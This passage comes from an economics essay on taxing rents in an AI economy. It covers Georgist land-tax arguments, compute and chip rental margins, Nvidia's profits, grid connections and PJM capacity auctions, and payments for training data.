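George argued that the community could fairly take land rent because the community had created it. Charles Hooper, quoted in an Econlib (2012) post, objects that land in Tokyo is worth more than land in Mississippi because of what people have built nearby, so a tax on one site is a tax on improvements to the neighbouring sites. But the tax discourages those improvements only if the people making them also own the land that gains value. This could matter to a company building a new town, but hardly to someone putting up a single block of flats.

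Korinek and Stiglitz make an argument like George's about AI. They say the public should share in the gains because private innovations in the field built on publicly funded research. In *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI*, Korinek (2020) bases the argument partly on luck. Chance always plays an important part in which technologies succeed, though people who profit from a new technology like to attribute their gains to hard work.

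These are reasons to think a tax fair, but it could still do harm. A model that relies on decades of public research may also need billions in private money before anyone can use it. A tax that takes the return on that money will discourage the next investment, however much the company owes to the public.

### Does somebody have to discover land?

Bryan Caplan and Zachary Gochenour argue that even the value of land is partly a return on investment. The land is already there, but somebody has to discover what it is good for, and a tax on its full value removes the reward for finding out.

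Caplan gave an example in a post for Econlib (2012). A company can spend $900,000 on exploration and find oil worth $1 million after the cost of extraction. Without a tax, it makes $100,000. With a 99% tax on the value of the land, including the oil, it keeps $10,000 of the million and loses $890,000. Once the company has found the oil, the tax gives it no reason to leave the oil in the ground, but a company that expects the tax will not explore. *An entrepreneurial critique of Georgism* (Gochenour and Caplan, 2013) turned the argument into a formal model of search.

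They think the problem extends far beyond oil. In *Progress or Poverty*, an essay for the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Gochenour imagines a man who buys an empty lot, canvasses the neighbourhood and opens a barbecue restaurant. It does well for ten years and then burns down, leaving the lot empty again. Everyone now knows that a restaurant can succeed there, so the lot is worth more than he paid. A tax on its "unimproved" value would take part of the value he discovered. Gochenour concludes that land rent is a quasi-rent, which rewards people for working out how to use land.

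The Georgist economist Fred Foldvary replied that this stretches the meaning of land. In *The Geolibertarian Ethics of Land Rent* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2012), he treats the value that exploration adds as a product of labour and capital, and says it should be exempt from a land tax. A person who both owns land and explores it earns rent as the owner and wages or profit as the explorer. His *Reply to the Caplan and Gochenour critique of Georgism* (2014) adds that discovering a resource is not the same as producing it.

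The government could let the oil company deduct its exploration costs. The 99% tax would then apply to $100,000 instead of $1 million, so the company would gain $1,000 by searching. In the comments on Caplan's post, Gochenour agreed that a deduction would help. But he objected that people search for much more than minerals, and that if every useful idea about a site counts as an improvement, there will be no land value left to tax.

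This answer works better in theory than for an ordinary city site. Most of the value of a plot in a city centre comes from its location, which everyone already knows. The restaurant owner also keeps ten years of profits before the fire. A private landlord won't lower the rent to reward a tenant's market research either, yet people still rent premises and open restaurants. The objection is much more serious for minerals. Cato Unbound's *Property, Georgism, and the Safety Net* (2014) notes that even the price of undeveloped land with a known deposit includes the work of finding it.

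Many governments already have a partial solution for minerals, as one reader replied to Caplan: they auction licences to explore and extract. A company that expects to spend $900,000 finding oil worth $1 million can bid up to $100,000 for the licence and still be willing to search. Because the auction happens before exploration, it collects only the rent that companies expect, whereas a tax on the finished well also takes revenue they need to recover the cost of the search.

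An auction works only if companies trust the government not to tax the well again when they find oil. Caplan doubts that a government with a 99% land tax could credibly promise to spare new discoveries. He cites Uganda, where Idi Amin expelled about 60,000 people of Indian origin in the early 1970s and took their land. Very few accepted an invitation to return in 1998. The violent expropriation of a minority is a poor guide to how investors would react to a tax passed by a parliament. But trust is still a problem, because in the five-developer example, a government that had promised a 10% tax would be tempted to raise it as soon as the winner announced a profit of 50 billion.

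### When rent and capital income look the same

A government that cannot separate rent from the normal return has to tax both at one rate. Korinek and Lockwood examine this problem in a model of an economy where human labour no longer matters for production. Output comes from two inputs:

Y = A K^γ F^(1−γ)

Here Y is output, A is the level of productivity, and K is reproducible capital such as machines. F is a fixed factor, which nobody can produce. The number γ is between 0 and 1, and in a competitive market it is the share of income that goes to owners of K. Owners of F receive the rest.

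Suppose γ is 0.5 and output without taxes is 100. Owners of the fixed factor then receive 50. A 32% tax on their income raises 16 and leaves output at 100, because F stays the same and the tax does not change the return on machines.

A 20% tax on all income also raises 16 in the long run, but it does much more damage because it falls on machines as well as the fixed factor. People save and invest in machines until the after-tax return falls to the level they require. The tax takes a fifth of the return, so they stop sooner. If machines don't wear out, the stock of machines ends up 36% smaller and output falls by a fifth, to 80. The government collects 20% of that, which is 16.

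Korinek and Lockwood do not begin with either tax, since a tax on consumption can do the same job. A 25% consumption tax, for example, is equivalent to a 20% tax on income from the fixed factor plus a one-off tax on the capital that people already own. But evasion and administrative costs may limit how high a consumption tax can go. If so, the government should tax the fixed factor until the following condition holds:

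Cov(u′(c), f) = 0

Here u′(c) is the benefit a person gets from one more unit of consumption, which is smaller for richer people, and f is how much of the fixed factor she owns. As long as the owners are richer than average, the covariance between the two is negative, and taxing the owners to pay everyone an equal amount raises total welfare. The government should stop raising the tax when people who own more of the factor benefit as much from extra consumption as people who own less.

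If a government must tax rent and returns on investment at the same rate, that rate should be higher than it would be in an economy with no fixed factor. Part of the revenue comes from rent, which the tax cannot discourage, so each increase in the rate does less harm for the money it raises. The best rate is higher when the fixed factor earns a larger share of income and when its ownership is more unequal. A government that cannot separate the two kinds of income therefore still has a reason to tax capital income, but doing so gives up some growth.

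In the model, everyone knows which factor is fixed. Korinek and Lockwood suggest several candidates in an AI economy, including radio spectrum, orbital slots for satellites and the rare earth deposits needed for computing hardware. They warn that heavy taxes on something only temporarily scarce would reduce growth. Heavy taxes on rare earths could easily have this effect, because the known deposits are fixed today but investors may find more if they expect to profit from looking.

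## Does compute earn a rent?

Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the processing they supply. Nvidia and its suppliers make the chips. Cloud companies buy them, house them and rent out their processing time. In the autumn of 2026 chip makers and cloud companies could both charge far more than their costs, but the cloud companies' high prices are likely to end sooner.

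### What a chip would rent for in a competitive market

In a competitive market, the rental on an asset just covers the cost of owning and running it, which economists call its user cost:

competitive yearly rental = purchase price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) + running costs

The interest rate stands for the normal return on the money tied up in the asset, and depreciation is the share of its value it loses in a year. Anything an owner earns above these two combined is a scarcity margin.

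*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) takes most of the necessary figures from company filings. The data-centre company IREN is building a site for Microsoft where the servers cost $29.0 million per megawatt of computing equipment and the buildings cost another $14 million to $16 million per megawatt. A megawatt powers roughly 500 of Nvidia's recent chips, so each chip costs about $58,000 with its share of the server, plus about $30,000 for its share of the building. IREN borrows at 9% when the customer has weaker credit than Microsoft.

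Suppose that servers last five years and buildings twenty, and that power, staff and repairs cost $4,000 a year for each chip.

| Cost of one chip | Calculation | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server | 58,000 × (9% + 20%) | 16,820 |
| Share of the building | 30,000 × (9% + 5%) | 4,200 |
| Power, staff and repairs | Assumed | 4,000 |
| Total | | 25,020 |

That comes to $2.86 an hour for a chip that is never idle. The market price of Nvidia's B300 chip on 28 November 2026 was $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The difference, nearly three quarters of the price, was scarcity margin.

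Less favourable assumptions shrink the margin but do not remove it. Bank of America's highest estimate of the building cost is $57 million per megawatt. At that cost, a chip that loses 40% of its value in the first year and is idle a third of the time would need to earn about $8.45 an hour.

### Who receives the scarcity margin

Few owners rent out all their chips at the short-term price. Cape Fear Advisors found that customers who commit for longer pay much less. The last column below shows the prices per megawatt, assuming 500 chips per megawatt.

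| Contract | Price per megawatt-year | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | About $40 million | About $9.10 |
| IREN, three years | More than $20 million | More than $4.50 |
| Nvidia renting from IREN, five years | $18.2 to $18.7 million | About $4.20 |
| Nscale, average of long contracts | $13.45 million | About $3.10 |
| Microsoft renting from IREN, five years | $9.7 million | About $2.20 |

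IREN is roughly covering its costs on the Microsoft contract and earns little or no scarcity margin. The user cost calculated above, $12.5 million per megawatt, is too high for this contract. The formula charges interest on the full purchase price, which is right only for the first year, and IREN could borrow at about 7.1% for this contract because Microsoft is a safe customer. Spread evenly over the contract at that rate, the cost is about $10.5 million a year. Microsoft also paid for about a third of the chips in advance.

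Microsoft gets the benefit, not IREN. HSBC estimates that the largest cloud companies earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year, while Microsoft pays IREN $9.7 million. A tax based on the market value of computing time would therefore fall on IREN, the wrong company. If the government charged IREN half the difference between the short-term price and the user cost, IREN would owe about $13.8 million per megawatt, more than its entire revenue from the contract.

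The long contracts also suggest how long the market expects the shortage to last. Nvidia will pay IREN about $91 million per megawatt over five years. If the first year is worth the short-term price of $40 million, the other four are worth an average of $12.8 million a year, almost exactly the user cost. That would fit a shortage of about a year. This inference is rough because the companies signed these contracts at different times, for different chips, and did not all measure megawatts the same way. Owners also accept a lower price in return for certainty. CoreWeave recently renewed a contract for older A100 chips for three years at close to its usual one-year price, which suggests at least one customer expects the shortage to continue.

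Markets have been wrong about chip rental prices before. TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) reports that the rental price of Nvidia's B200 chip reached $6.11 an hour on 30 May 2026 and then fell, and that traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted it would pass that level again. By early November it was nearly $10. Much of the autumn margin on chips already in use was therefore probably income that their owners had not counted on when they bought them.

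### How supply responds

Companies buy more chips when chip rental prices are high, whereas the supply of land is fixed. The largest cloud companies spent $60.1 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The growth rates in that summary imply that they spent about $35 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Spending by smaller AI cloud companies and other businesses nearly tripled over the same period, from about $16 billion to $47.5 billion.

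More compute is on the way. Nvidia has raised its commitments to buy from suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. It expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, which covers most of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

Rental prices had begun to fall by late November. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reported that the B300's price had fallen 24% since its mid-October peak and the older H200's 16% since 11 November. SpaceX, which rents out large numbers of chips, cut its price for small groups of recent Nvidia chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers at 23% below the market price. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers,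 Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

The shortage may not be over, despite a few weeks of falling prices. The B200's price recovered by 4.7% in the last full week of November. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said small installations were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters cost more. Even after its fall, the B300 rented for nearly four times its estimated user cost.

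Unlike land, chips also lose value quickly. The H200 is only one generation older than the B300, yet it rented for 40% less in November. In 2025 Amazon shortened the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast. An owner who collects a large margin this year may be using it to recover the cost of a chip that few people will want in four years.

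A lasting tax on chips would therefore be passed on in the rental price, like Marshall's tax on printing presses. An annual tax of 5% on a $58,000 chip adds $2,900 a year to its user cost, or 33 cents an hour. Owners will buy fewer chips until the rental price has risen by that amount, unless Nvidia cuts its price. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing compute in the near term because it would discourage investment.

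### How much of Nvidia's profit is rent

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, so it kept 56 cents of each dollar of sales after tax. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. Revenue had doubled in a year, and the gross margin had risen slightly.

These profits could still be a reward for risk, since many chip companies have failed. The calculation used for the five AI developers can roughly allow for this. Nvidia's gross profit was about $86.7 billion, and it spent $9.2 billion on research and other operating expenses. Suppose only one in five companies spending that much succeeds, and investors require a 10% return. The winner's gross profit would have to cover five times $9.2 billion plus 10%, or $50.6 billion. That leaves about $36 billion of rent in one quarter, nearly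 half of Nvidia's operating profit.

The true rent could be higher than $36 billion, because the research behind today's chips happened when Nvidia's budgets were much smaller. It could also be lower if the odds of success were worse than one in five or if investors had to wait many years for their money. The estimate therefore shows only that the rent could be large even after generous allowances for failure.

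### Profits further up the chain

Nvidia depends on suppliers that have few competitors. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures its chips, and SK hynix in South Korea is a leading maker of the fast memory that sits beside them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. For the third quarter of 2025, TSMC reported an operating profit of about 51% of revenue, SK hynix 47% and ASML 33%. Nvidia reported 63% for almost the same period.

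Suppliers receive much less of the money from AI chips than these percentages suggest. The direct cost of everything Nvidia sold in its latest quarter was about $29 billion. If suppliers kept half of that as profit, their profit would have been less than a fifth of Nvidia's. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports an estimate that memory will account for $1.5 million of the future system's price, or about 7%.

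Some of the suppliers' profit is also quasi-rent. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, when memory was in surplus, and an operating profit of 11.4 trillion won in a single quarter of 2025. A tax that took most of the profit in good years and gave no relief in bad ones would discourage SK hynix from building factories. ASML's machines took decades to develop, and in 2012 three of its largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought shares in the company and helped pay for its research. ASML's position may be the hardest in the chain to challenge, but its profit margin is the lowest of the four.

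### Will competitors enter?

The case for treating Nvidia's profit as monopoly rent is that it has lasted even though rivals have had a strong incentive to compete for it. Nvidia's gross margin has been above 70% in nearly every quarter since mid-2023. To compete, a rival needs a good design, software that developers are willing to learn, and manufacturing capacity at TSMC, where Nvidia is already a very large customer.

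The opposing case is that Nvidia took risks that few others wanted. In 2007, long before there was a large AI market, it released CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips for general computing. It still carries some of its customers' risk. In July 2026 it had $36 billion of commitments to AI cloud companies for computing capacity, which those companies can sell to someone else instead whenever they can get a higher price. If the rental market collapses, Nvidia could end up paying for capacity that nobody else wants.

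That history is a better reason to protect the rewards for future inventors than to leave Nvidia's current profit untaxed. Hardly anyone in 2007 could have expected $65 billion a quarter, so that prospect cannot have persuaded Nvidia to invest, but the prospect of similar profits may persuade a rival to invest today. A permanent tax on successful chip designers, with no relief for those that fail, would weaken the competition that could bring prices down.

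Some of that competition already exists. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them. Amazon also designs chips for its data centres. Yet the largest cloud companies increased their spending on Nvidia's products by about 70% in the following year, so their own chips have supplemented Nvidia's more than they have replaced them. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% next quarter. This could be an early effect of competition, but more expensive components or the cost of launching a new product could also explain it.

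Chinese companies such as Huawei also make AI chips, and Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China. This is limited evidence of competition, because US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Huawei does not have to beat them there.

The controls also create a scarcity margin. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia has set overseas cloud partners a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and that the black-market price of a rack of B300s has risen to $2.8 million. Smugglers and middlemen collect part of that margin and are unlikely to declare it to a tax office.

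### Which compute income a government could tax

A government could tax the scarcity margin on chips that companies bought before it announced the tax. An owner renting out a B300 at the November price receives about $95,000 a year, including a scarcity margin of $70,000 above the user cost. A one-off tax of half that margin would take $35,000, and the chip would still be well worth running. Invoices show when a company bought its chips, so the government could separate old chips from new ones more easily than with most kinds of capital. Korinek and Stiglitz require this separation for taxing a windfall.

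The opportunity to tax this rent would probably last a year or two, until enough new chips arrive. The tax would also have to fall on whoever earns the margin under the contracts, so Microsoft would pay tax on the margin it earns from IREN's chips. It would work only once, because investors who expected another such tax would build less.

Nvidia's rent is a better candidate for a lasting tax, because it has lasted through several years of attempts to compete with the company. A tax on profit above the normal return, with full relief for losses, would not deter rivals from entering. It would not need an end date, because it would collect less as rivals reduced the rent.

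Most countries could not levy such a tax on the chip makers, because Nvidia's rent arises mainly in the United States and its suppliers' rents mainly in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. A country that only hosts data centres can tax their owners' temporary margin, but if it tries to capture Nvidia's profit by taxing chip imports, companies can install their next chips elsewhere.

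## Do energy, grid connections and data centre sites earn a rent?

A data centre needs electricity, a site, and power lines to connect the two. Companies can build more power plants, but nobody can make more land beside an existing substation, and utilities need years to build high-voltage lines. Power plants, connections and well-placed sites now earn more than a normal return. Much of that extra income should disappear as companies build plants and lines, although a few locations may keep an advantage for decades.

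### How a data centre gets connected

A developer first secures a site and asks the local utility for a connection. The utility's engineers model whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and list the upgrades needed. Once the developer signs an agreement and pays a deposit, the utility obtains permits, orders transformers and builds the upgrades. Utilities generally handle requests in the order they receive them, so an early application is valuable in itself.

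Loudoun County in Virginia, outside Washington, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In 2022 Dominion Energy, the region's main utility, warned developers that its lines in the east of the county could not carry much more load for several years. In 2024 it said the largest new data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection.

New power plants wait in a separate queue. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, has to study each plant before it can connect. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, found that gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from application to connection agreement. A data centre can be running within two or three years if the lines are ready, so demand can grow much faster than supply.

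PJM has since started to study projects in batches and to require larger deposits, which discourage speculative applications. Developers submitted 811 projects to the first batch under the new rules, with a combined capacity of 220 GW, compared with the region's forecast peak summer demand of 156 GW in 2026. Developers will abandon many of these projects, but the number of applications suggests that the supply of power plants is far from fixed in the long run.

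### What existing power plants earn

PJM pays power plants to be available, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays* (2026) explains that plant owners bid in an auction to promise capacity for a future year. PJM usually holds the auction three years ahead but held the latest one about 23 months ahead. Every successful bidder receives the same price. The table applies the prices in PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) to a plant with 1,000 MW of accredited capacity, which is its output adjusted for how reliably it runs.

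| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Payment to a 1,000 MW plant |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $11 million |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $99 million |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $120 million |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $122 million |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $119 million |

The auction for 2028 was worth $16.4 billion. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW of the 138,318 MW that PJM bought, so they will receive about $62 million of that. Nearly all the rest goes to plants that already exist, and some to customers who promise to cut their demand. (Plants that sold their capacity earlier under long contracts may not receive the higher price, just as IREN does not receive the market price for Microsoft's chips.)

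Data centres caused much of the increase. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributed to data centres $6.3 billion of the latest auction's total and nearly half of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions. Capacity prices also helped raise average household electricity bills in New Jersey by between 17% and 20% in 2025.

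The monitor's estimates also show that supply barely responds in the short run. Lahvis and colleagues report that data centres and other large new customers raised the total cost of the 2026 auction by 82.1% but the amount of capacity by only 0.7%. The price therefore rose by about 81%, which implies a supply elasticity of about 0.01, so over one auction the supply of power plants is almost as fixed as the supply of land.

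Most of an existing plant's extra income is a windfall, because its owner built it without expecting these prices. Some old plants would close without capacity payments, so not all of the price is rent. But PJM paid only $165 per MW-day for 2018, half of today's price, and still bought more capacity than it needed.

The windfall would be larger without the price cap that PJM agreed on with state governors and federal regulators. When PJM simulated the latest auction without the cap, the price rose to about $555 and the total cost rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM obtained only 77 MW more capacity. The cap works like a 100% tax on capacity income above $325, with the proceeds going to electricity customers, including data centres. PJM cautions that owners might have made different offers without a cap, and that a cap can reduce investment.

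The same price is too low to pay for many new plants. By early 2026, some estimates put the cost of an efficient gas plant at about $3 million per MW, up from between $1.1 million and $1.4 million for plants due to open in 2026 and 2027. At 9%, interest on the new cost is $270,000 per MW a year, before depreciation or fuel. A capacity payment of at most $119,000 covers less than half of that, and the plant has to earn the rest by selling electricity. At the old cost, the payment would have roughly covered the interest.

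Part of the increase goes to the three companies that make most large gas turbines, Mitsubishi, GE Vernova and Siemens. Lahvis and colleagues report that turbine makers charge reservation fees and higher prices for early delivery. The manufacturers are expanding cautiously because earlier booms left them with too many factories. Their extra income may therefore be a quasi-rent, and a tax on it could make them expand even more slowly.

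Investors also worry that the rules will change. Each auction guarantees a price for one year, while a plant has to recover its cost over decades. Capacity from new, upgraded and reactivated plants fell from 774 MW in the auction for 2027 to 525 MW in the auction for 2028, according to PJM. A tax on plants' capacity income would discourage investment further unless it exempted new plants and investors believed the exemption would last.

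Some of the high price may come from PJM's own calculations. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, estimate that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own energy model. Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, reports that in November 2026 the market monitor and state consumer advocates urged PJM to delay its December auction until it took data centres out of the demand forecast. If critics are right about the forecast or the model, PJM could remove part of the rent by correcting it, without a tax.

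### What an early connection is worth

Suppose one site can open a 100 MW data centre two years before any rival can get power. Until the rivals open, it earns $1 million per MW a year above its costs and a normal return. The head start is worth

100 MW × $1 million × 2 years = $200 million

before discounting. If the money arrives at the end of each year and investors require 10%, the value today is about $174 million.

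Who gets this money depends on who controls the connection when the shortage becomes known. If a landowner controls it and several developers want the site, they will bid up the price by as much as $174 million, and the winner will earn only a normal return. A developer who bought the site earlier at an ordinary price keeps the gain. If she has already let the building at a fixed rent, her tenant gets it. The utility usually gets none of it, because regulators base its charges on its costs. The county collects a little through property taxes on the land and the computers in the building.

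A new power line removes the scarcity value by letting rivals connect. If the utility announces that the line will open after one year instead of two, the head start is worth only $100 million before discounting, and the site's price falls that day. If the line opens at once, the head start is worth nothing and the owner has only the ordinary value of the land. Owners of connected sites therefore have a reason to oppose new lines.

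In PJM's simulation without the cap, capacity around Chicago would cost about $777 per MW-day, $222 more than elsewhere, because existing lines could not bring in enough power. A plant there would earn an extra $81,000 a year for each MW. Enough new transmission would eliminate the difference.

Land prices near data centres are high. In 2025 the investment firm SDC Capital Partners paid about $615 million for 97 acres in Loudoun County, Virginia, or more than $6 million an acre. In neighbouring Prince William County, Amazon paid about $700 million for 193 acres, or $3.6 million an acre. Farmland elsewhere in the state sells for thousands of dollars an acre.

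If an acre can hold 4 MW of data centre, the Loudoun buyer paid about $1.6 million per MW, close to the $1.74 million that the two-year head start is worth in the example. The comparison is rough because the price also reflects planning permission and the county's dense network of fibre-optic cables. Permission became harder to get in 2025, when Loudoun ended developers' automatic right to build data centres.

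Land near the cables could keep its advantage for decades, because companies whose services need a fast response will pay to be close to the cables and to each other. Training an AI model does not require such a location, so developers can look for cheap land wherever there is power. That limits how much rent landowners in any one county can collect from AI.

The margin on a connected site can overlap with the margin on chips. When chips are short, their owners collect most of what customers will pay for computing. More of that money goes to the owners of powered sites when companies have chips they cannot plug in because connections are short. A government that estimated the two margins separately and taxed each in full could tax the same income twice.

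### Will land take everything in the end?

Even if the present shortages end, land could receive a growing share of income in the long run. George argued in *Progress and Poverty* that labour-saving inventions raise rent because they let people produce more, which requires more land. Production spreads to poorer sites, and the rent of better sites rises, as in Ricardo's example. If machines did all the work, George wrote, "Wages would be nothing, and interest would be nothing, while rent would take everything." In his theory, interest would disappear because capital is a product of labour, and machines made without labour would be too plentiful to earn anything.

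Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar result in a model where machines can fully replace workers. If companies can make more of everything else they need, they build more equipment to go with the new machines, and wages need not fall in the long run. But if production also needs land or another resource in fixed supply, competition drives up its price, wages fall and the owners of the resource receive the rents. Since a tax on those rents would not reduce the supply of the resource, the government could use the revenue to compensate workers in full.

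Land's share of income can grow only if land is hard to replace with other inputs, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. The table starts with land receiving 5% of income and shows how that share changes as all other inputs grow while land stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Land's share after other inputs grow tenfold | After they grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
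| 0.5 (land is hard to replace) | 34% | 84% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 (land is easy to replace) | 1.6% | 0.5% |

George's argument has little historical support so far. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an estimate that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share has been fairly flat. Labour-saving machines have spread throughout the economy since George wrote, but people have also found ways to get more from each acre. Korinek and Stiglitz expect inventors to concentrate on using less land if land becomes the main constraint. AI could speed up that work too.

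Land can also make workers poorer through the housing market. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that people who grow rich from AI can outbid workers for homes near city centres, even if factories need no scarce land. This requires only that workers' incomes fail to keep up with those of other bidders.

Growiec and colleagues expect a different bottleneck, the physical capital that software runs on, such as compute and robots. In their model, once AI can do all essential work, software is plentiful, this capital is the scarcest input, and its share of income approaches 100%. The model leaves out land and energy, but they suggest that taxing land and energy would eventually have similar effects to taxing capital, because data centres and robots need both. They rate the effect on inequality as weaker or less certain than that of a capital tax.

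Their conclusion depends on physical capital growing more slowly than AI software and on ownership of that capital remaining unequal, but not on capital being in fixed supply. Companies can build more data centres and robots, so a tax on compute could reduce inequality but also discourage investment. Landowners would receive the gains only later, if companies could build almost unlimited machines but ran out of places to put or power them.

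### Taxing sites, connections and electricity

A government could tax the value of connected sites, sell early connections, or tax electricity. The table applies one version of each to the 100 MW site.

| Policy | Revenue during the two-year head start | Revenue after rivals connect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% annual tax on land value | About $13 million from the scarcity value | Nothing from the scarcity value, but still a share of the land's lasting rent |
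| Auction of the early connection | Up to $174 million, paid at the start | Nothing |
| Electricity tax of $10 per MWh | About $17.5 million | About $8.8 million a year |

A land value tax captures little of the rent from a temporary shortage. When the interest rate is 5%, an annual tax of 5% takes half of a permanent rent, but it can tax the head start only twice, and by the second year the head start's value has fallen to $91 million. The tax works much better on lasting advantages, such as being close to Loudoun's cables. It would also recover some of the tax breaks that states give data centres, because developers who expect a tax break will pay more for land. If a developer pays for her own substation, the assessor should treat it as an improvement and leave it out of the land's value.

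An auction collects far more of the value of getting a grid connection early. As with oil licences, developers would bid before building, so they could still expect a normal return. A queue gives connections away to whoever applied first, which encourages people to apply for power they may never use.

The auction revenue should go to electricity customers or the state, because a utility that kept it would profit from delaying new lines. The auction rules would also have to stop a large AI company from buying connections merely to keep them from competitors. Developers who have already spent money on their place in the queue would have a strong claim to keep it, so an auction would be easiest to introduce for new capacity.

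A fixed fee is simpler, but the regulator has to guess the right level. A fee of $1 million per MW would raise $100 million from the site and leave up to $74 million for its owner. A fee of $2 million per MW would exceed the value of the head start, so the developer would wait for the new line and the early capacity would go unused. A fee that covers only the cost of upgrading the grid spares other customers that cost, but collects none of the scarcity value.

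Regulators can also shrink the rent by making more connections possible. Under terms that PJM (2026) set out in January, large new customers can either bring their own new generation or accept cuts to their supply when the grid is short of power. A data centre that can switch off for a few hours on the hottest days needs less spare capacity, so the grid can serve more data centres. PJM also plans a special auction for more capacity, because it expects data centre demand to grow by as much as 70 GW by 2038 (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

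An ordinary electricity tax charges a company for the power it uses, not the rent it earns. A data centre with a valuable head start pays the same as one that uses as much power but barely covers its costs. The tax also continues after a new power line has removed the scarcity value. As with a lasting tax on chips, customers would eventually pay it through higher prices.

A low tax rate would do little harm to data centres. A tax of $10 per MWh adds about $175 a year to the $25,020 cost of owning and running one of Nvidia's recent chips, or 0.7%. The same tax could hurt an aluminium smelter or another business that spends much more of its budget on power.

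There are other reasons to tax electricity. Growiec and colleagues note that utilities already meter its use, so the tax would be easier to administer than a tax on robots. A tax on carbon emissions from power generation could also raise money while reducing pollution. Such a tax is meant to change companies' behaviour, whereas a good rent tax leaves it unchanged.

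## Do data and model weights earn a rent?

Unlike a plot of land, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can be used by any number of companies at once, because they are files and copying a file costs almost nothing. They are scarce only if the owner keeps them secret, the law forbids copying, or making another version costs a lot.

Land is physically and permanently scarce, whereas a leak, a court ruling or a rival's new model can make a dataset or a model's weights worthless in a day. Rent also directs land to whoever can use it best, while a fee for data or weights does harm by excluding people who could have used them without depriving anyone else. In this respect, income from data and weights resembles monopoly rent, and a tax would take part of it without opening up access.

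### Four kinds of data

| Kind of data | What keeps it scarce | What could end the scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Very little, since many developers already have copies | Not applicable |
| Archives of books and news | Copyright and paywalls | Courts that allow training without a licence |
| User records, such as searches and chats | Secrecy and privacy law | Rivals that attract users of their own |
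| Records nobody can recreate | Nobody can go back in time to collect them | Other data that serve the same purpose |

Public web text is essential to AI models, but it gives no developer much of an advantage because they all have it. Competition should therefore pass most of the text's value on to customers. New text is harder to get. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, cite a survey in which 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs. Such blocking gave developers that already had copies of older pages an advantage over newcomers.

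User data could earn a rent for companies like Google and Meta, which train models on data from their own platforms and restrict rivals' access to it. But Korinek and Vipra don't think user data is the main source of improvement in AI models. They also cite work by Joshua Gans showing that if each addition of data is worth much less than the last, companies that have fallen behind can benefit more from extra data than leading companies can.

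Records that nobody can recreate are the most like land. No rival can reproduce a hospital's thirty years of patient records, because nobody can go back and examine those patients. A tax on income from the old records would not reduce their number, although a hospital that expected the tax to continue might keep poorer records in future. If a public health service owns the records, the government can charge for access and does not need a tax.

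### What developers have paid for data

The largest payment so far is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, which a federal judge approved in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and rights holders had claimed 91% of them, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides expected the first payments to go out in late November. Veltman (2026) found in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some authors thought the money was small compensation for the threat AI poses to them.

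However, the settlement does not set a price for training. Judge William Alsup had ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of them from pirate websites. Under that ruling, a developer can buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it without paying the author anything more. At $20 a copy, the 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million, under 1% of the settlement.

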